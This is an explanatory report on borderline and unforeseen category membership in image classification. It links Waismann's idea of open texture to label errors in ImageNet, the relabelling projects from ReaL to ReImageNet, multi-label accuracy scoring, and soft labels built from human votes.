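# Borderline and unforeseen category membership in machine perception

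## What makes membership in a category unclear

Image classification is the task of assigning a photograph to one category from a fixed list. Researchers test a classification system by comparing its answer with the photograph's existing label, which they call the ground truth, whatever its source. One photograph in the field's best-known test collection shows a bagel before baking. Its ground truth is "dough", but a leading system answered "bagel". In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) asked whether the system should be penalized for that answer, and were inclined to think not. Careful people could choose different labels while agreeing about everything in the picture, including what the object is made of and that it has not been baked.

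The scoring method assumes that each photograph has a right answer. This assumption is harmless for most photographs, but it can fail for different reasons, some of which have more to do with the words on the list than with the systems or the photographs.

### How an image classifier reaches an answer

A standard classifier is a neural network, in effect a very long formula containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in the brightness and colour values of the pixels and produces one score for each class on the list. A score can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

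p(k) = exp(s(k)) / [exp(s(1)) + exp(s(2)) + … + exp(s(K))]

Here s(k) is the score for class k, K is the number of classes, and exp is the exponential function. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there were only three classes, and the network gave the unbaked bagel a score of 3.0 for "bagel", 2.5 for "dough" and 0 for "jigsaw puzzle". The exponentials are about 20.1, 12.2 and 1, so the probabilities are about 60%, 37% and 3%, and the classifier outputs "bagel".

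Training sets the weights. Developers show the network many labelled photographs and adjust the weights in small steps to reduce a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the labelled class. If the bagel photograph were labelled "dough", the penalty would be −ln(0.37), or about 1.0, and the adjustment would raise the score for "dough" and lower the score for "bagel". The label "bagel" would have the opposite effect. The network therefore learns where its labellers tend to draw the line between classes. Developers then test it on photographs held back from training. Its top-1 accuracy is the share of these photographs for which its most probable class matches the ground truth.

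Softmax makes the class probabilities sum to one, so a higher probability for "bagel" means a lower total for the other classes, even when the object is both bagel and dough. An even split between two classes doesn't show why the case is hard. Among newer systems, image-text matching models score how well each class name fits the picture, and multimodal language models answer in free text, which evaluators then match to a class on the list. But evaluators still score all these systems against the same ground truth.

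Most of the evidence about disputed labels comes from one dataset, ImageNet. Its creators introduced it in 2009 and took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words into synsets, one for each meaning. "Crane" has one synset for the bird and another for the machine. Nearly everyone uses the 2012 version, ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) lists over a million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers never published the test labels, so researchers test their systems on the validation images instead. According to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), accuracy on those 50,000 images is still the most widely reported figure in visual recognition. The best system in that paper's comparison matches the original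 label on 91.3% of the images that show at least one listed object. The failures, about 9%, are few enough that doubtful labels could account for a good part of them.

### Waismann's open texture

"Verifiability" (1945), by the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, gives the classic account of how an ordinary word can leave a case undecided. Waismann rejected the view that a statement about a physical object means no more than the set of experiences that would prove it true. He argued that no set of experiences ever proves such a statement conclusively, because of the words in it.

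*Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) quotes at length Waismann's opening case, which starts from the statement that there is a cat next door. He imagines going in, seeing the cat, patting it and making it purr. Then he supposes that the creature later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. It is unclear whether it would be a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. *Rethinking Hart* (Zeifert, 2020) collects other cases from Waismann's paper. In one, a friend vanishes as Waismann goes to shake his hand, then reappears a few seconds later, solid to the touch. In another, a being looks, speaks and behaves like a man but is only one span tall, roughly the width of a spread hand. In a third, a substance looks like gold and passes every chemical test for gold, but gives off a new sort of radiation. Waismann concedes that such things do not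 happen, but his argument requires only that they could.

Waismann argued that most empirical concepts are "not delimited in all possible directions", because people draw boundaries only where they have needed them. They have needed to distinguish gold from other metals, but not to decide whether something otherwise like gold that emitted radiation would count as gold. Ogleznev (2022), in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, explains that verification is incomplete because the definitions of the words are incomplete, and that the definitions are incomplete because a description of a real thing can always include one more detail. A triangle, by contrast, is completely described by the lengths of its three sides, so Waismann held that mathematical concepts are closed. That may not be true of all of them. Shapiro (2025), in *Semantic indeterminacy,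 concept sharpening, and set theories*, points out that geometers proved theorems about polyhedra for centuries before anything settled whether a solid shaped like a picture frame counts as a polyhedron.

Waismann called this feature of concepts open texture. By Shapiro and Roberts's definition, a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor any fact about the world determines whether the word applies. Interpreters differ on where open texture comes from. In *Open Texture*, Margalit attributes it to our inability to foresee every situation in which a word might have to apply. Ogleznev thinks it is also part of the nature of empirical concepts, regardless of what happens in the future.

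Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness, which is the lack of a sharp boundary along a known scale. His examples of vague words were "heap" and "pink". A rule can make a vague word precise, such as Shapiro and Roberts's rule that a man is tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. No rule written today can do the same for open texture, because nobody can predict what will raise the next doubt. The distinction is less sharp than Waismann suggested, since both produce borderline cases, which competent and fully informed speakers can neither clearly include in a category nor clearly exclude from it. Shapiro concedes that this definition seems to fit both the middling shades of pink and the giant cat. He suggests that the cat differs because such cases turn up "out of the blue".

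Some unforeseen cases are real. Shapiro and Roberts borrow an example from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy. For most of history, the woman who produced the egg also gave birth, so speakers needed no rule for which role made someone a "mother". Reproductive medicine separated the two roles, and there was no existing answer to which woman is the real mother. Speakers can rule on the new case, give the word two senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". Each of these is a stipulation, a decision about a case that no discovery would settle.

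Many philosophers, following Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, hold that a word like "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the familiar samples, so physicists will eventually be able to determine whether Waismann's radiating metal is gold. If they are right, Waismann picked a bad example, but their argument does little to show that words like "chair" or "mother" have settled boundaries.

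The other concerns the argument itself. Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, argues that Waismann does not properly separate semantic points, about what a word's meaning leaves undetermined, from epistemic ones, about what a speaker does not know. He finds Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose drafts Waismann had read, more precise on this. The cat passage supports the complaint. Waismann first asks whether he can be absolutely certain that the animal is a cat, which is a question about his knowledge. He then asks what he should say when it turns gigantic, and a person could know everything about the animal and still be unable to answer. The example of the vanishing friend is even less clear, since the obvious worry there is hallucination. The criticism does not undermine the stronger half of the argument. Shapiro and Roberts advise readers not to rely on Waismann's talk of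 verification, and their definition does not use it. The distinction matters a great deal for disputed photographs, because more information can remedy ignorance but cannot fill a gap in a word's meaning.

### Five reasons for a disputed label

Some disputes come from label errors, which are labels that are wrong by the category's own agreed definition. Volkov and colleagues show a photograph of a suspension bridge whose ground truth label is "pier", an error that is clear on a second look. Other errors take more research to find. A snake in the dataset was labeled "Saharan horned viper", a species that looks almost exactly like the sidewinder to a non-expert. The reviewers traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah and changed the label to "sidewinder". Calling a label wrong requires an agreed definition, and ImageNet does not always provide one. Kisel and colleagues found that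 WordNet defines a "tiger cat" by its striped coat and a "tabby" by a grey or tawny coat mottled with black. Both are ImageNet classes, and many ordinary cats fit both descriptions.

A label can also depend on a fact that settles membership but need not be visible in the image. Two of the photographs in Volkov and colleagues' study show a white, creamy substance on someone's skin. They read one as body paint, because the background looks like a festival, and the other as sunscreen, because the woman is on a beach in a bikini and a sun hat. They admit that either reading could fit either picture. Each picture still has a correct label, which the person who applied the cream knows. Vasudevan and colleagues recovered a fact of this kind after a system found a taxi in a picture where the car had no taxi markings beyond its yellow paint. The reviewers recognised a bridge in the background, worked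 out the city from it, and confirmed that the system was right by finding that taxis there were the same model with the same style of number plate.

More evidence could settle both kinds of dispute, at least in principle. It could not settle the remaining three.

An image is multi-label when more than one category on the list is correct for it. In one photograph that ImageNet labels "computer mouse", Kisel and colleagues counted objects from at least 11 other ImageNet classes, including a keyboard, a monitor, a printer and a desk. A single object can also fit more than one category. A woollen cardigan, for example, is correctly labelled both "cardigan" and "wool", which are separate ImageNet classes. The difficulty in these cases comes from requiring one label, not from a lack of information, and it goes away once scorers accept any of the correct labels.

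Vagueness needs a different remedy, which is to set a cutoff. Volkov and colleagues wanted to draw a box around every object, but this was tedious for photographs full of barrels or guinea pigs, so they allowed a single box tagged "crowd" and set the threshold at five objects. Inspecting the barrels could not have told them which number to choose, and a project that chose ten would not have been mistaken. Epistemicists are philosophers who believe that every vague word has a sharp boundary but that nobody can find out where it lies, so even on their view closer inspection would not help.

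An unbaked bagel is hard to classify for two possible reasons. Baking is gradual, so there is no clear point at which dough becomes a bagel, and a raw bagel may also deserve both labels. Reviewers who disagree about which reason applies will also disagree about whether to set a cut-off in baking time or accept either label.

Membership can also be unclear because nobody foresaw the case. Suppose someone photographed Waismann's imaginary one-span man next to a ruler, in perfect focus. Even with a complete medical record, a labeller might not be able to tell whether "man" is correct, because English speakers have never had to decide whether the word applies to such a being. Someone would have to stipulate an answer. ImageNet is a poor place to look for a real example, since its makers gathered photographs by searching the web for categories that already had names. Its gaps are mostly categories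 that have a name in English but are missing from its list. For example, one system called a chinchilla a "hamster", and Vasudevan and colleagues note that ImageNet has no chinchilla class.

People usually attribute this openness to value concepts, such as harm, cruelty or fairness, which are used to evaluate or guide action. H. L. A. Hart, who brought the term "open texture" into legal philosophy, had rules of conduct in mind. But Waismann's own examples were a cat, a friend, a small man and a piece of metal, so the categories used in object and face recognition may be open in the same way. If disputes over photographs nearly always came from mistakes and hidden facts, these categories would differ in kind from fairness, because better evidence would settle disputes over photographs but not disputes over fairness. If a fair number come from vagueness or unforeseen cases, openness alone cannot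 distinguish value concepts, and any difference in kind has to rest on something else, perhaps on the fact that calling an act cruel guides what people do.

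## How ImageNet was labelled and what relabelling found

Each ImageNet photograph got its label from a search query, before anyone on the project had looked at it. Reviewers could then keep or discard the photograph, but they could not change its label. This method made it cheap to collect millions of images, but it also caused many of the faults that later projects found. Some are plain errors, and others come from requiring a single label where several are correct.

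### From search query to label

*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) describes the original procedure, and *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains how the organisers of an annual competition reused it for the 1,000-class version. For each synset, the team sent WordNet's synonyms to several image search engines. Each engine returned at most a thousand or so pictures per query, so the team varied the queries. They added a word from the parent synset if it appeared in the definition, searching for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" as well as "whippet", and they translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced over 10,000 candidates per synset on average, but image search at the time was only about 10% accurate, so most of them did not show what the team had searched for.

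Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then sorted the candidates. A worker saw a set of pictures, the definition of one synset and a link to Wikipedia, and picked the pictures that contained an object in that synset. The instructions encouraged workers to accept a picture even if the object was partly hidden or the scene was cluttered.

Several workers voted on each picture, and narrow classes needed more votes than broad ones. Six randomly chosen workers disagreed about which pictures showed a Burmese cat. Deng and colleagues had at least ten workers judge a sample of pictures from each class (synset), then used those votes to estimate how reliable a smaller number of votes would be. Two yes votes with no dissent meant a 97% chance that a picture showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat. Workers then voted on each remaining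 picture until the estimated probability passed a threshold. Because the estimates came from the votes of similar workers, this method would not catch a mistake that most workers shared.

Each picture kept in the dataset had one label, the synset whose query had retrieved it. An independent group checked a sample of synsets and found that 99.7% of the pictures were correctly labelled. Russakovsky and colleagues later checked 1,500 of the competition's test images by hand and found five errors, which is also an accuracy of 99.7%.

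Later projects estimated a share of wrong labels many times higher than the early checks had. This is most likely because the early checkers, like the workers before them, looked at one label at a time and judged whether it was acceptable.

### How each step goes wrong

Search engines match words, so a query can return pictures of the wrong thing. WordNet defines "sunglass" as a convex lens that focuses the sun's rays to start a fire, but according to Kisel and colleagues, the pictures in this class show sunglasses, which already had their own class. The ImageNet team also removed duplicates only within a synset, so a picture found for two synsets could enter the dataset under both labels. Kisel and colleagues found 29 pairs of identical pictures in the validation set whose two copies had different labels. A further 797 validation images also appear in the training set under other labels,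 so a classifier that had memorised its training data perfectly would get them wrong.

The yes-or-no question let many of these errors through. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, show a feather boa that workers had accepted as a "quill" and a school bus that they had accepted as a "passenger car". Both labels look reasonable to someone who doesn't know that ImageNet also has classes for feather boas and school buses, and the workers had no way to know this. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, add that untrained people cannot be expected to tell apart ImageNet's 24 breeds of terrier. When they repeated the yes-or-no task with about 14 possible labels per picture, workers often accepted several labels that could not all be true of the same object. A "yes" was therefore weak evidence that no better label existed,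 and in practice the search engine's results determined the label.

Giving each image a single label leaves out other correct answers, even when that label is right. The competition's organisers tried to avoid overlap by choosing 1,000 synsets, none of which sat above another in WordNet's hierarchy. Some classes still overlap, since "bathtub" and "tub" are both classes and every bathtub is a tub. Objects from classes that don't overlap can also appear in the same photograph, as desks and keyboards do.

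### The corrections of 2020 to 2022

Three teams published relabellings in 2020. Shankar and colleagues, in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, relabelled 20,000 of the 50,000 validation images. According to Vasudevan and colleagues, Shankar's team collected the predictions of 70 models for each image and had three experts review them. Roughly a fifth of the images had more than one valid label.

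Tsipras and colleagues took 10,000 images, ten from each class. They first used the yes-or-no task to narrow down the possible labels. New workers then saw the remaining labels side by side, chose one for each distinct object, and said which object was the main one. The team found that 2,156 images had objects from at least two classes. In 650 of these, most workers chose a different main object from the one ImageNet had labelled. The label might be "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, when the more prominent object was a "military uniform". Models scored about ten points lower on the multi-object images than on the rest, but the gap almost disappeared when a label for any object in the picture counted as correct.

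Beyer and colleagues reassessed the whole validation set and called the new labels ReaL, for Reassessed Labels. They began with 19 models and kept six whose combined suggestions included 97% of the labels that five computer vision experts had given to a trial set of 256 images. If all six models agreed with the original label, the team kept it without review, which left 24,889 images to check. Five raters looked at each of these images alongside up to eight possible labels. They answered "yes" or "no" only if they were 95% sure, and "maybe" otherwise. A statistical model combined the answers, giving less weight to raters who seemed to make more errors. For animals, the original label counted as a sixth rater. This process produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images and left the other 3,163 without a label.

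The original ImageNet labels scored 90.02% against the new ones, and two of the models scored slightly higher, at about 90.5%. Beyer and colleagues also found that some models were too good at matching the old labels. Pictures labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so a system that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the original about 30% of the time, but two leading models matched it 71% of the time. Nothing about the scene makes "desktop computer" more correct than "monitor", so these models must have learned which of several correct labels ImageNet tends to use.

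In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels and sent only those to Mechanical Turk workers. Vasudevan and colleagues report the 2021 paper's estimate of the error rate as 5.83%. This is best read as a minimum, since nobody checked the labels that the algorithm didn't flag.

By 2022 the best models were making so few mistakes that people could review them all. Vasudevan and colleagues scored a model with three billion parameters on the 20,000 images that Shankar and colleagues had relabelled, accepting any valid label. The model made 676 apparent mistakes. A panel of five reviewed them and discussed every new prediction they disagreed on, often changing their minds when one member noticed something the others had missed. The panel concluded that 298 of the 676, or 44%, should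 not count against the model. These included correct answers, unclear cases and pictures with a faulty ground truth. The panel judged 41% of the remaining 378 to be major errors, such as calling a picture of dough a "jigsaw puzzle".

No earlier reviewer had seen 221 of the 676 predictions, because no earlier model had made them. The panel judged 140 of these correct. A list of accepted answers built from older models' predictions will therefore miss some of a better model's correct answers, and these will be counted as mistakes. The review could also err in the model's favour, because the panel looked only at apparent mistakes and so never saw predictions that matched a wrong label.

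These projects also disagreed with one another. Kisel and colleagues found that 57% of the validation images had reviews from more than one study, but only 33% of the whole set had identical labels from every study that reviewed them. They then hired an expert to relabel four classes from the weasel family. The original labels were right for 68% of the pictures labelled "mink", 44% for "weasel", 32% for "polecat" and 2% for "black-footed ferret". Only one picture in the last class shows a black-footed ferret, and most of the others show domestic ferrets. A majority vote among more untrained workers wouldn't have helped, since they tend to make the same mistake.

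### ReImageNet

In August 2026, Volkov and colleagues released ReImageNet, a new set of labels for the whole validation set. They trained seven annotators in-house instead of hiring a crowd, and sorted the 1,000 classes into 97 related groups so that each person worked with a few easily confused classes at a time. The annotators first looked through the pictures in each class and wrote a working definition in a shared table. They then drew a box around each object and labelled it. An object detector suggested up to five boxes per picture, and an image-text matching model suggested 20 classes with example pictures. The team secretly gave some pictures to several annotators to compare their answers.

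The team had expected to fix the guidelines in advance, but new edge cases kept coming up in the group chat, and the rules changed during the work. The most important change narrowed which objects to label. The first rule was to label every object that belonged to a listed class. Annotators who zoomed in kept finding things such as a sock a few dozen pixels wide next to a fountain, which they could recognise only from its surroundings, and the labels came to depend on how hard each person had looked. The new rule covered only objects that stand out when a person first sees the picture. The team also added tags for recurring puzzles, including one for renditions such as toys and drawings.

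The annotators are still making a second pass through the pictures, now with suggestions from multimodal language models. In an earlier trial on difficult pictures, they accepted or added such a model's answer in about half the cases where it disagreed with them.

About 12% of the original labels are wrong according to the new ones, including those of the 3.8% of images that show no object from any of the 1,000 classes. 33.3% of the images have more than one valid class under the new labels. The published counts are 1,886 images with no valid class and 4,150 with a valid class but the wrong original label, a total of 6,036 out of 50,000.

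All seven annotators have a European background, and none is an expert on animal species. They could easily repeat the kind of errors that the expert found among the weasels, although they did consult iNaturalist, a website of photographs that experts have checked.

### Definitions rewritten to fit the pictures

The number of labels counted as wrong depends on what the classes mean, and Volkov and colleagues had to decide this for many classes. The original workers checked pictures against a definition, whereas the new annotators started from the pictures and looked for a definition that fitted them.

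WordNet defines the "tiger cat" class by a striped coat, and its pictures in ImageNet show striped domestic cats, oncillas (small wild cats from Central and South America) and tigers. The tigers are label errors, since ImageNet has a separate class for them. Whether the oncillas are also errors depends on which meaning of "tiger cat" the class was for. WordNet has a second "tiger cat" synset for a wild cat, and Kisel and colleagues believe that English speakers use the phrase more often for wild cats than for striped pets. When Kisel and colleagues ran an image-text matching model on the training pictures from this class, it classified 57% as "tabby", 24% as "tiger" and only 7% as "tiger cat".

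"Laptop" and "notebook" caused a different problem. WordNet defines a laptop as a portable computer small enough to use in your lap and a notebook as a small compact portable computer. People now use the words interchangeably, and the same model classified 36% of the "laptop" pictures as laptops and 45% as notebooks. Looking more closely at the pictures would not separate them into two classes. The relabellers treat the two labels as equivalent.

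The class "ear, spike, capitulum" is supposed to contain the spikes of grain plants, but nearly all its pictures show maize. Volkov and colleagues prefer changing a class's name or definition to removing pictures. Under the WordNet definition, this label might well be an error for a picture of loose cobs on a plate, but the same label is correct if the class is redefined as maize.

The 12% therefore depends partly on how the team defined the classes, and a stricter team would have reported a higher figure. Definitions that fit the validation pictures may also not suit the training set, as Volkov and colleagues acknowledge. For example, every validation picture labelled "canoe" shows a kayak, so "kayak" would be a better name for the class in that set, but most of the training pictures for the class show canoes.

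Nobody had settled what an entry on ImageNet's list meant, so the team stipulated a meaning. None of this is open texture in Waismann's sense, because English speakers know what a tiger and a corn cob are.

### Why the multi-label rates differ

Volkov and colleagues compare their rate of 33.3% with those from four earlier projects: 11.0% for Northcutt and colleagues, 14.9% for ReaL, 18.3% for Shankar and colleagues, and 21.6% for Tsipras and colleagues. These percentages do not measure the same thing, so the differences between them don't necessarily mean that people became more observant over time.

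The lowest rate of images with more than one label, 11% (597 of 5,440), comes from a small and unusual sample, because the study sent only suspicious labels to reviewers. The ReaL rate is 15% (7,443 of 50,000), but Beyer and colleagues never checked about half of those images, and an unchecked image could not gain a second label. Among the 24,889 images that raters did check, the rate is 30%. That overstates the rate for the full set, because the checked images were the ones on which a model had disagreed with the label, but it shows how much the unchecked images lower the ReaL rate.

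Other differences come from the rules for counting. Tsipras and colleagues allowed one label per object but treated a car and its wheel as two objects. ReImageNet gives two labels to the woollen cardigan. It also gives two to an agaric, a kind of mushroom, because the software automatically adds the broader class "mushroom". Volkov and colleagues attribute their high rate to the early rule of labelling everything visible. A project that from the start counted only what people notice at a glance would probably have reported less than 33.3%.

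"Noticeable" is a vague word, so there is no exact share of multi-label images. But every project found that a single label is clearly inadequate for a large minority of the pictures.

### Scoring with several correct answers

Once a picture can have several labels, top-1 accuracy needs a new definition. Volkov and colleagues use a version of the ReaL measure that also handles duplicate classes:

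accuracy = (1 / |I \ N|) × the sum of α(i) over all images i in I \ N

α(i) = 1 if p(i) is in L\*(i), and 0 otherwise

L\*(i) = L(i) ∪ {b : {a, b} is in E for some a in L(i)}

Here I is the set of test images and N is the set of images with no valid class, so I \ N is the set of remaining images and |I \ N| is their number. The model's most probable class for image i is p(i), and L(i) is the set of labels that the annotators gave it. E is a list of pairs of equivalent labels, such as laptop and notebook. L\*(i) is L(i) plus any label that E pairs with one in L(i).

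Beyer and colleagues show a photograph of a portable computer whose original label is "laptop". Their raters accepted "laptop", "notebook" and "computer keyboard". Volkov and colleagues told their annotators to pick one of two synonyms and stick to it, so suppose an annotator gave this photograph the labels L = {notebook, computer keyboard}. The pair {laptop, notebook} is in E, so L\* = {notebook, computer keyboard, laptop}. A model gets α = 1 for answering "laptop", "notebook" or "computer keyboard", and 0 for answering "desk". Under the original scoring, only "laptop" would have counted as correct. The formula leaves 48,114 images in the test, so this photograph counts for about 0.002 percentage points of the score.

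This scoring is lenient, since a model can pass by naming a minor object. Accuracy barely changes between pictures with two labels and pictures with six or more, even though more labels give a model more chances to be right. Volkov and colleagues suggest that clutter offsets these extra chances, because pictures with many labels tend to show complicated scenes full of small objects.

The new labels and scoring changed the results as follows, in percent of the 48,114 images:

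| Model | Type | Original labels | ReImageNet | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | multimodal language model | 72.5 | 77.6 | +5.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | multimodal language model | 71.0 | 77.0 | +6.1 |
| Gemma 4 | multimodal language model | 69.5 | 74.9 | +5.4 |
| SigLIP | image-text matching | 84.9 | 87.9 | +3.0 |
| SigLIP2 | image-text matching | 85.8 | 88.4 | +2.6 |
| SigLIP2-g | image-text matching | 86.7 | 89.0 | +2.3 |
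| DINOv3 | uses ImageNet's training labels | 86.5 | 87.7 | +1.2 |
| EfficientNetV2 | uses ImageNet's training labels | 87.1 | 88.2 | +1.2 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | uses ImageNet's training labels | 89.8 | 90.5 | +0.7 |
| EVA-02 | uses ImageNet's training labels | 91.3 | 91.4 | +0.1 |

Models trained on ImageNet's original labels gained least from the relabelling. They had learned the labelling habits behind those labels as well as the categories, and lost that advantage when the labels were corrected. Among pictures with a single valid label, EVA-02 beats GPT-5.4 by 97% to 81% where the annotators kept the original label, but GPT-5.4 leads by 46% to 36% where they replaced it. Both models score low on the pictures with replaced labels, so many of these pictures are probably hard as well as mislabelled. Some of the other models' gains may also come from the annotation process, because the annotators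 saw suggestions from models of those types. Volkov and colleagues hid which model had made each suggestion, but accept that the suggestions could still have nudged annotators towards certain labels.

### The images that every classifier gets wrong

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, November 2026) examines a common way to build a harder test, which is to keep only the images that models fail on. A good classifier will be marked wrong whenever the label is wrong, so such a test should fill up with label errors. Guo ran 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels over the validation set and used ReImageNet to check the results. The error rates exclude images on which the annotators were unsure, about 2% of the set.

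All 66 classifiers got the same 1,892 images wrong. Of the 1,833 with a definite annotation, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which is what someone building a hard test would be looking for.

Guo relates the two error rates by the equation θ = πc/f, where π is the share of wrong labels among all images, f is the share of images that every classifier fails on, c is the share of wrongly labelled images in that group, and θ is the share of wrong labels within it. With θ = 0.61, π = 0.111 and f at about 0.037, c is roughly 0.21. So about a fifth of the wrongly labelled images were ones that all 66 classifiers failed on, compared with fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled images.

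The effect appears in at least one published test. About half of ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that an image-text matching model could not classify with any crop its builders tried, comes from ImageNet itself. Guo found that 32% of those images had no correct label among the accepted answers. But the final step in building ImageNet-A, another test of this kind, was to pick out clear pictures by hand. One annotator labelled a sample of ImageNet-A without seeing any model's answers, and about 10% of the test's labels in that sample were wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole.

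### What the remaining 14% consists of

Guo's results depend on ReImageNet being right, so he repeated the analysis with ReaL. The share of wrong labels among the images that all 66 classifiers missed rose to 69%, and the main finding held. But the two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. If each project had rejected as many labels as it did but chosen them at random, they would still have agreed on about 77% of images, because both accept most labels. Of the 9,858 labels that at least one project rejected, both rejected 3,008, or fewer than a third.

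The disputed 14% is 6,850 images. In 4,448 of them, only ReaL counts against the original label, and Guo traces this mainly to images for which the raters accepted no label. The raters had been told to say "yes" only if they were 95% sure, so an image they were unsure about could easily end up with no label, and Guo's analysis then counts the original label as wrong. Many of these disputes may reflect the raters' caution more than disagreement about what the image shows.

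The other 2,402 labels are wrong according to ReImageNet alone. The shortcuts in ReaL are a likely cause. Beyer and colleagues kept a label without checking it if six models agreed with it, and those models could have learned the same error from the training set. For animals, they also gave the original label a vote. Either shortcut could have left a domestic ferret labelled "black-footed ferret". Some of the 2,402 must also be mistakes by the ReImageNet annotators, and others will come from their revised definitions.

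Most of these causes are oversights, missing expertise, different standards of confidence or different readings of the class list, rather than unclear boundaries. More evidence or a shared set of rules would resolve them. Sometimes that evidence is unavailable. Kisel and colleagues' expert could not identify 30% of the "mink" pictures because the animal was too far away or partly hidden, but those animals still belong to some definite species. Borderline cases are probably a small part of the 14%.

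Borderline cases could still exceed the 14%, because both projects accept several labels per picture. If each had accepted "dough" and "bagel" for the unbaked bagel, the picture would count as an agreement. A better test would be to give reviewers a sample of disputed pictures, one set of definitions and all the evidence they asked for, and then count the remaining disputes. Vasudevan and colleagues' panel came closest. After looking up landmarks and arguing over individual pictures, its members still described some of the model's minor mistakes as so subtle that trained people might debate whether they were mistakes.

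## Labels that record disagreement

Scoring against several accepted labels gives a system full credit for any of them, whether people split evenly between them or nearly all prefer one. Some researchers therefore ask many people to label the same photograph and use each class's share of the votes as the ground truth. If 30 of 50 people say "bagel" and 20 say "dough", the label is 0.6 bagel and 0.4 dough. This is called a soft label, as opposed to a hard label, which names a single class.

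### Cups, bowls and bookends

Linguists and psychologists were collecting such splits decades earlier. In "The Boundaries of Words and Their Meanings" (1973), William Labov showed people drawings of containers, ranging from an ordinary cup to something much wider, and asked them to name each one. Fewer people said "cup" as the containers got wider, but there was no width at which everyone switched to "bowl". People switched at narrower widths when Labov asked them to imagine the container full of mashed potatoes. By his definition, a cup is about as deep as it is wide, but its proportions can vary more if it has other typical features, such as a single handle or a use for hot drinks.

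McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, also tested whether people give the same answers twice. Thirty Princeton undergraduates judged whether each of 540 items belonged to a named category, such as whether an apple is a fruit. They judged all the items again in a second session, which was four weeks later according to Hampton, Dubois and Yeh (2006) in *Effects of Classification Context on Categorization in Natural Categories*. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category. The first group agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, and they gave the same answers both times. On moderately typical items, such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and often reversed their own earlier answers. According to a summary quoted in *Concepts Don't Work That Way*, they changed 22% of their answers on these items, but under 3% on the clear ones.

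Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed these results using a threshold model. In this model, a person compares the item with an idealised member of the category and says yes if the two are similar enough. If the comparison or the threshold shifts a little between occasions, an item near the threshold can get different answers. The model fits well, with a correlation of 0.85 across 324 borderline items between the share of yes answers predicted from typicality and the actual share.

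### Scoring a model against the votes

The usual score for a soft label is cross-entropy, which is the training penalty from the start of this report averaged over the votes:

H(p, q) = −[p(1) ln q(1) + p(2) ln q(2) + … + p(K) ln q(K)]

Here p(k) is the share of people who chose class k, and q(k) is the model's probability for that class. Lower scores are better. Suppose 60% of people choose "bagel" and 40% choose "dough". A model that assigns these classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 scores −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 0.67. A model that assigns them 0.99 and 0.01 scores about 1.85, nearly all of it because it assigned only 0.01 to "dough", which 40% of people chose.

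| Model's answer (bagel/dough) | Top-1 result if the label is "bagel" | Penalty with the hard label "bagel" | Cross-entropy with the soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6/0.4 | correct | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.99/0.01 | correct | 0.01 | 1.85 |

Top-1 accuracy is the same for both models. The hard-label penalty is lower for the overconfident model, but the soft-label penalty is higher. No model can have a soft-label penalty below 0.67 on this photograph, because people disagree about its label. Researchers often subtract this minimum and report the remainder, the KL divergence, which is 0 for the first model and about 1.18 for the second.

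A soft label needs a lot of votes. If 60% of people would choose the other label and 40% would say "dough", there is a 32% chance that most of a group of five voters will say "dough".

### Training on human votes

The best-known collection of votes is CIFAR-10H, from Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. It covers 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as cat, dog, ship and truck. Mechanical Turk workers labelled 200 images each, and the team kept 511,400 judgments, about 51 per image. Guo finds that the most common vote contradicts the existing label for only 0.8% of the images. The votes therefore mainly add information about how people split.

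Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of network on these images, once with hard labels and once with soft ones. Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 photographs, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a less similar set in which, for example, a zebra counted as a horse. The networks trained on soft labels were also much less confident when they were wrong, but only slightly less confident when they were right.

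Later work finds that soft labels help more clearly in matching human votes than in accuracy. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, used 1,103 CIFAR-10H images, chosen to include many that people disagreed about. Soft labels cut the KL divergence from 0.60 to 0.41, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, trained the network on one randomly drawn vote per image in each pass through the data. Over many passes, this gives the same average penalty as a soft label. With all the votes available, both methods reached a cross-entropy of about 0.51, compared with 0.73 for majority labels. With only five votes per image, drawing single votes did slightly better than soft labels (0.56 against 0.59), but the difference, measured over five training runs, was not statistically significant after correction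 for multiple comparisons.

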